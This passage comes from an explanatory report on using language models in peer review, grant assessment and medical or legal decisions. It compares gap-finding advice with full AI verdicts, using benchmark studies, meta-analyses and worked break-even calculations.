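Working in stages helped with every type, but the system still missed more than a third of the weaknesses. It did worst on significance, which depends on knowledge from outside the paper. The stage that looked for weaknesses in significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some that it had found.

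The survey comments fit this result. The most common complaint was that the AI misjudged how new or important a paper was. Other complaints were about nitpicking and excessive length. The benchmark could not measure nitpicking, because it counted the planted weaknesses that a review caught and did not penalize false or trivial objections.

### Comments on a reviewer's own review

In 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tried a different design in a randomized study. An AI offered suggestions after reviewers had written their own reviews. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, report that 27% of the reviewers who accepted this feedback then changed their reviews.

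The 27% revision rate is high compared with that of the veterinary radiologists who decided first, who hardly ever changed a diagnosis. But rewording a vague criticism is easy, whereas changing a diagnosis means admitting a mistake. A reviewer can also improve the text of a review without changing the score, so the 27% is not evidence that ICLR accepted better papers.

### Planted defects in grant proposals

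Unlike conference reviewers, who judge finished work, grant reviewers judge a plan. They must decide whether the team can do the work on time and within budget, and whether it would matter if they succeeded. Funders keep proposals confidential, so researchers have had few to study.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, avoided this problem by deliberately damaging real proposals. They obtained six computer science proposals to EPSRC, the British funder for engineering and physical sciences, and designed 42 defects affecting funding, timeline, competency, alignment, clarity or impact. For example, they inflated a budget, removed the justification for a cost, or extended the project beyond the funding call's limit. Applying every defect to every proposal gives 252 damaged versions.

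An AI review got full credit only if it mentioned the defect, or an obvious consequence of it, as a fault. Three other language models judged this by majority vote. Thorne and colleagues compared three ways of producing the reviews:

- One prompt containing the whole proposal, the funding call and the review guidelines.
- Separate reviews of related groups of sections, such as team capability or funding and resources.
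- A "council" of five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who wrote reviews and ranked one another's before a chair combined them.

Reviewing proposals section by section caught significantly more defects than the other methods and scored proposals more reliably. The council of five personas took far more computing but did no better than the single prompt. Each persona was a prompt to a language model, and telling a model to be sceptical gives it no new knowledge of the project.

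The models readily detected problems of alignment but largely missed flaws in clarity. This matters because the experienced EPSRC reviewers who helped shape the test had complained about unexplained acronyms and dense passages they had to reread. A language model may not flag an acronym that would confuse a person, because the acronym appeared thousands of times in its training data.

People who assessed the AI's feedback found most of it valid, but it focused more on compliance than on the proposal as a whole. That limits how much such advice can improve funding decisions, because a panel choosing between two sound proposals needs to know which idea is more promising, and a list of missing cost justifications will not settle that. The feedback could still save reviewers time by showing which parts of a proposal are incomplete.

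The test used a fairly small model because the proposals had to stay on the researchers' own machines. A leading model from late 2026 would probably catch more. The test also involved no funding decisions, so it measured the quality of the advice but not its effect on people.

### Tools that score proposals

Other grant-review tools give a score, which makes them recommendations. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to EPSRC and its counterpart for the social sciences. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best model's score, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.17 with the panel's.

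These figures look poor, but experts do not agree much with one another either.

| | Two people | The model and one person |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Panel members | 0.38 | 0.14 |

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that two reviewers would put a random pair of applications in the same order about 58% of the time. The model and a reviewer would agree on the order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore matched a reviewer almost as often as another reviewer did, though it was given only two sections of each application.

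It matched panel members much less well. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members agree more because they interpret the scale more consistently. However, panel members read the reviewers' scores before giving their own, so some of their agreement may come from anchoring on those scores.

Agreement with experts is also a doubtful goal. Sandström and Thelwall tested models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. An earlier study of the same competition had found that women needed to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would have reproduced that bias. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it was given only titles and summaries, but 0.24 when it was given the full proposals. The sample was small, but if the scores came from a careful assessment of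 the plans, one would expect the full proposals to raise the correlation.

At least one funder, the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, already uses such scores. It sends the proposals that a language model scores lowest to two experts for a quick look. If both experts also consider a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it. All other proposals get three detailed expert reviews. Sandström and Thelwall report that this has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed.

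The safeguard depends on the experts' independence. Suppose the model and both experts would each wrongly call a good proposal weak 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong about only 0.8% of good proposals (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But experts who know that a proposal reached them because it scored badly have in effect seen the model's recommendation. In MIT Solve's experiment, people were especially likely to follow a rejection when it came with reasons, which gives "la Caixa" some reason not to show its experts the model's reasoning.

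### What funders let reviewers do

Funders have mostly kept reviewers from using AI. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. That December, the US National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. In Britain, according to Thorne and colleagues, applicants may use generative AI to brainstorm, structure and edit proposals, but reviewers may not use it at all.

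The main reason for these rules is confidentiality. A proposal contains unpublished ideas and personal details, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot shares them with an outside company. The rules apply as much to asking an AI for gaps as to asking it for a recommendation, because the reviewer shares the same text either way.

Funders can instead run a model themselves. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees EPSRC, gave Thelwall and colleagues access to applications only inside a secure system cut off from the internet, where UKRI staff installed the software. The researchers had to use models small enough to run there. The evidence on grants therefore comes largely from weaker models than the one AAAI used, and a funder that followed the same rules would get weaker advice.

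The bans also have drawbacks. Applications to UKRI have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share that win funding has fallen from 36% to 19%. Sandström and Thelwall were told that academics turn down nine out of ten of UKRI's review requests.

Bans also don't stop people from using AI. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2026 report in Nature that more than half of researchers use it in peer review, often against guidance. They also cite a study by Russo Latona and colleagues in which AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. Funders rank proposals against one another, so such an effect would matter less if it applied to every proposal. When only some reviewers secretly use AI, a proposal's chances depend partly on whether its reviewers follow the rules.

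## What is lost when the AI keeps its verdict to itself?

If an AI is right far more often than the doctor it advises, hiding its answer leaves her to make mistakes that seeing it could have prevented. This argument for giving verdicts has become stronger as AI has improved, and the best recent evidence for it comes from medicine.

### When the AI is far more accurate than the doctor

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients. It can ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without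 them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The study compared the system with individual physicians and did not test either kind of advice, but its results allow a rough comparison. A doctor who adopted the AI's diagnosis in half of the hard cases, chosen by coin toss, would be right about 60% of the time (0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 36%). Gap-finding advice would have to raise her accuracy from 36% to about 60% to match that. The AI's advantage over physicians is probably smaller in a real hospital, where doctors can consult specialists, though even on the typical cases it was 33 percentage points.

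Evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* study, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases.

Some models also seem better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possible ones, which is the material gap-finding advice needs. Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases in 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports failure rates above 80% when the models listed possible diagnoses and below 40% when they gave the final one. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that more than 90% of final diagnoses were correct, perhaps under more lenient scoring. Software that showed doctors only the list would hide the model's better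 output.

### What happens when people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

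The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One of the pooled studies used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. In classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, above what either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

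In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, usually the AI's own answer. The meta-analysis therefore can't show how people would have done if the AI had given them objections instead. But it suggests that people who are less accurate than the AI could do worse without its answer. On the hotel reviews, people with the AI's help scored 4 points below the AI because they sometimes wrongly overruled it, but 14 points above what they would have scored alone.

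AI agents now run an updated version (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) that covers newer experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

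The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that AI helped people more when it gave explanations, though this could reflect other features of the experiments.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from showing people an AI's reasons along with its answer, on one kind of task. Eighty people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, chosen so that the AI was right on about 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its written reasons were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI itself. They accepted more of its right answers (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% instead of 27.5%).

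The reasons may have helped because readers can check an argument about a short text line by line. Written explanations brought no significant improvement on abstract visual puzzles. Each group had only 20 people, and the MIT Solve experiment found that reasons made things worse. Still, a judge's work is more like a logic question than a visual puzzle, so a verdict with reasons she can check may be a stronger alternative to gap-finding advice than a bare "72% likely to be dismissed".

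### The break-even point

In the invented 100-case example from the discussion of measurement, people with a recommendation decide correctly in 95% of the cases the AI gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. With gap-finding advice, the figures are 82.5% and 70%. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then

accuracy with a recommendation = 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.20 + 0.75a

accuracy with gap-finding advice = 0.825a + 0.70(1 − a) = 0.70 + 0.125a

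The two are equal when 0.625a = 0.5, so the break-even point is an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| AI alone | People with a recommendation | People with gap-finding advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 81.9% |

Hiding the verdict of a 95% accurate AI loses more than nine correct decisions in every hundred. People would barely benefit from the AI's improvement, because they never see most of what it gets right.

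The recommendation is never the single best option in this table. Gap-finding advice works best when the AI is less than 80% accurate, and the AI alone works best when it is more than 80% accurate. All three are equal at 80% only because of the invented figures, but the result for very accurate AI fits the meta-analyses. A recommendation is then a compromise for decisions that a person has to make for legal or moral reasons.

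Gap-finding advice gains 50 points where the AI is wrong and loses 12.5 where it is right, so it breaks even when the AI is right 80% of the time (50 / (50 + 12.5)). Real experiments have found smaller gains. The critical-thinking dialogue that Tian and colleagues tested on house prices gained at most 13 points where the model was wrong and lost 8 where it was right, so it would break even at an AI accuracy of about 62% at most.

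People may also check an AI less as it becomes more accurate, so the 20% could fall. That would hardly matter with a 95% accurate AI. Even if people never caught one of its mistakes, they would still be right 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts every error equally. In every 100 cases, people given recommendations by a 95% accurate AI make 4.75 errors where the AI was right and 4 where it was wrong. With gap-finding advice, they make 16.6 errors where the AI was right and 1.5 where it was wrong. Gap-finding advice is therefore better even at 95% accuracy if an error where the AI was wrong does more than 4.75 times as much harm as an error where it was right. This could be the case if the AI's mistakes are mostly missed cancers and the doctors' own mistakes are mostly unnecessary scans.

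The sum also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from shared ones. In 10,000 appeals, the same AI would be wrong 500 times, and judges who received its recommendations would repeat 400 of those errors, perhaps mostly against one group of claimants. Judges who received gap-finding advice would make about twice as many errors in total, but these would be spread across many kinds of claimant. Shared errors are easier to correct once someone finds them, because one change to the software fixes them all. They may be harder to find if the appeal court uses the same software.

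Accountability is a reason to want a judge who has worked through the case herself. She has to give the worker reasons, and "the software is usually right" is not a reason the worker can answer. But the judge's ability to explain a mistake doesn't help a worker who wrongly loses her benefit, so accountability would have to matter a great deal to justify nine more wrong decisions per hundred.

The figures could fall over time if people lose skill. Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, so nobody can yet estimate the effect reliably.

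### Objections that reveal the verdict

One objection to hiding the verdict is that the gaps an AI points out can reveal it. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the Microsoft study, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. MAI-DxO linked these to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. If it had only pointed out that nobody had measured the patient's vitamin C, most doctors would have guessed the diagnosis.

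Experiments suggest that such leaks are common. In Tian and colleagues' study, people who saw only the evidence switched to the model's hidden prediction almost as often as people who saw the prediction itself. A leaked verdict can even be worse than an open one, because it can hide how unsure the system is. A judge who sees four objections to dismissing an appeal and one to allowing it can guess the system's verdict, but not that its confidence is only 72%.

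A leaked verdict does little harm when a doctor can test for the answer. She orders the vitamin C test, and the result decides the diagnosis whatever the AI predicted. A leak matters more in the disability appeal, because no test can show when the illness began. A system that only checks the file against a list of legal requirements avoids this problem because it doesn't form a verdict.

Designers can measure how much the AI's objections reveal its verdict. They could show the objections to one group and only the case file to another, and ask both to guess the verdict. If the first group guesses much better, the software is still indirectly recommending a verdict.

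### Equal space for unequal arguments

Advice that presents both sides can make a lopsided case look close. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely at first. One finding is 20 times as common with the first disease as with the second, and another is 0.8 times as common. The odds are then 20 × 0.8 = 16 to 1, so the first disease has a 94% probability. A display that gives each finding one paragraph would make that probability look more like 50%.

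A model told to argue for the weaker side will usually produce an argument, and fluent writing can hide how little support the argument has. This may be one reason debate did not help the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiment, although the length of the debates is another.

The software could address this by stating how strong each argument is, but a user could then add up the strengths to get a verdict, as with weights of evidence. Reporting that it found no serious objection would also reveal its verdict, like the green tick at Penda's clinics. So when one side is plainly stronger, advice on both sides will probably either mislead users about the balance or reveal the answer. Revealing the answer seems less harmful if the software's estimate is reliable.

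### Is it honest to withhold an answer?

A doctor might ask the system directly for the most likely diagnosis. If the system has calculated a 94% probability of scurvy, it would be evasive to reply with a list of missing tests and false to say it has no estimate.

Defenders of gap-finding advice can answer that withholding a verdict is not deception when the user knows about it. A law teacher who answers a question with another question isn't deceiving the students, because they understand the method. A hospital could likewise tell its doctors that the software calculates a diagnosis but does not show it, and explain why.

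This works for the doctor but not for her patient, who never agreed to the method. If a treatable illness gets worse while the doctor works through a list, the patient can fairly complain that the hospital already had the answer on a computer. The complaint is weaker if the AI is often wrong, because showing its answers would have harmed other patients, or if the software never calculates a diagnosis. But for a system as accurate as MAI-DxO was on its test cases, the hospital would need good evidence that hiding the diagnosis leads to better care.

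### Gaps first and the verdict last

Software could give both kinds of advice. It could list the gaps, let the judge form a view, and then show its verdict. She would consider the missing letter before any forecast could anchor her, and would still benefit from an accurate forecast.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this sequence. In their first experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

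| | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The late verdict helped these people more than it had helped the radiologists in the X-ray study, but their final accuracy was still far below what they had been told to expect from the AI. Each extra point of initial confidence cut their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

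The explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy. If people respond to gaps the same way once they have seen a verdict, listing the gaps after the verdict will do little, which is a reason to list them first. But the experiment did not include gaps. Seeing them first might make a judge less sure of herself and more open to the forecast, or it might convince her that she has already thought of everything.

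### A verdict on request, or only when confidence is high

Showing the verdict only on request answers much of the complaint about honesty. Its effect probably depends on how easy it is to ask. If asking takes one click on a button beside the case file, it may soon become routine. If asking takes effort, some people who need the verdict will not bother, as Penda found with its earlier on-request tool. People who are confidently wrong may be the least likely to ask.

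The software could instead show its verdict only when its confidence is high, and otherwise point out gaps. A related method improved accuracy in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, where people judged the sentences on which the AI's confidence was low.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a similar rule would have been on harder visual puzzles, using an AI that was right 60% of the time. The rule was to use the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for people alone and 60.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities for every option.

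The rule was calculated afterwards from the answers of 20 people, so no group has used it. The AI was sometimes confident and wrong, so the rule let through some errors that people had caught. The share of the AI's mistakes that ended in a right answer fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. A court using such a rule would need to check the AI's confidence against a reference standard, which is hard in appeals like the worker's. Judges would also learn that a list without a verdict means the software is unsure.

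The AI could also give a verdict on only part of the decision. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding was also exploratory. In the disability appeal, the software might estimate which onset dates fit the medical records, and the judge would decide whether to believe the worker's account. Dividing the work does not guarantee success, since the raters in Shi and colleagues' study caught fewer of the AI's errors when it had already filled in most of the subtasks.

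### A second opinion from another source

A critic from a separate source may catch errors that the first system can't. MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play five doctors, including its critic, "Dr. Challenger", who looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. 字母榜 reports that plain GPT-5 concentrated on nerve disease in the scurvy case and missed the diagnosis. The case shows that an AI can use objections internally and still give the doctor a verdict, though one case can't show which of the five roles made the difference.

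Two different models can give more independent opinions. Suppose each appeal has two possible outcomes and each model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the models will agree in 82% of appeals and be right in 98.8% of those. The tribunal could send the other 18% to a second judge.

If half of each model's errors are shared, the models will agree in 90% of appeals but be right in only 94.4% of those. Both will be wrong in 5% of all appeals, compared with 1% if their errors are unrelated, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors, which is likely if they were trained on the same past rulings. A judge who has seen neither model's output is a more independent check, so a tribunal could ask one to decide a random sample of the appeals on which the models agree.
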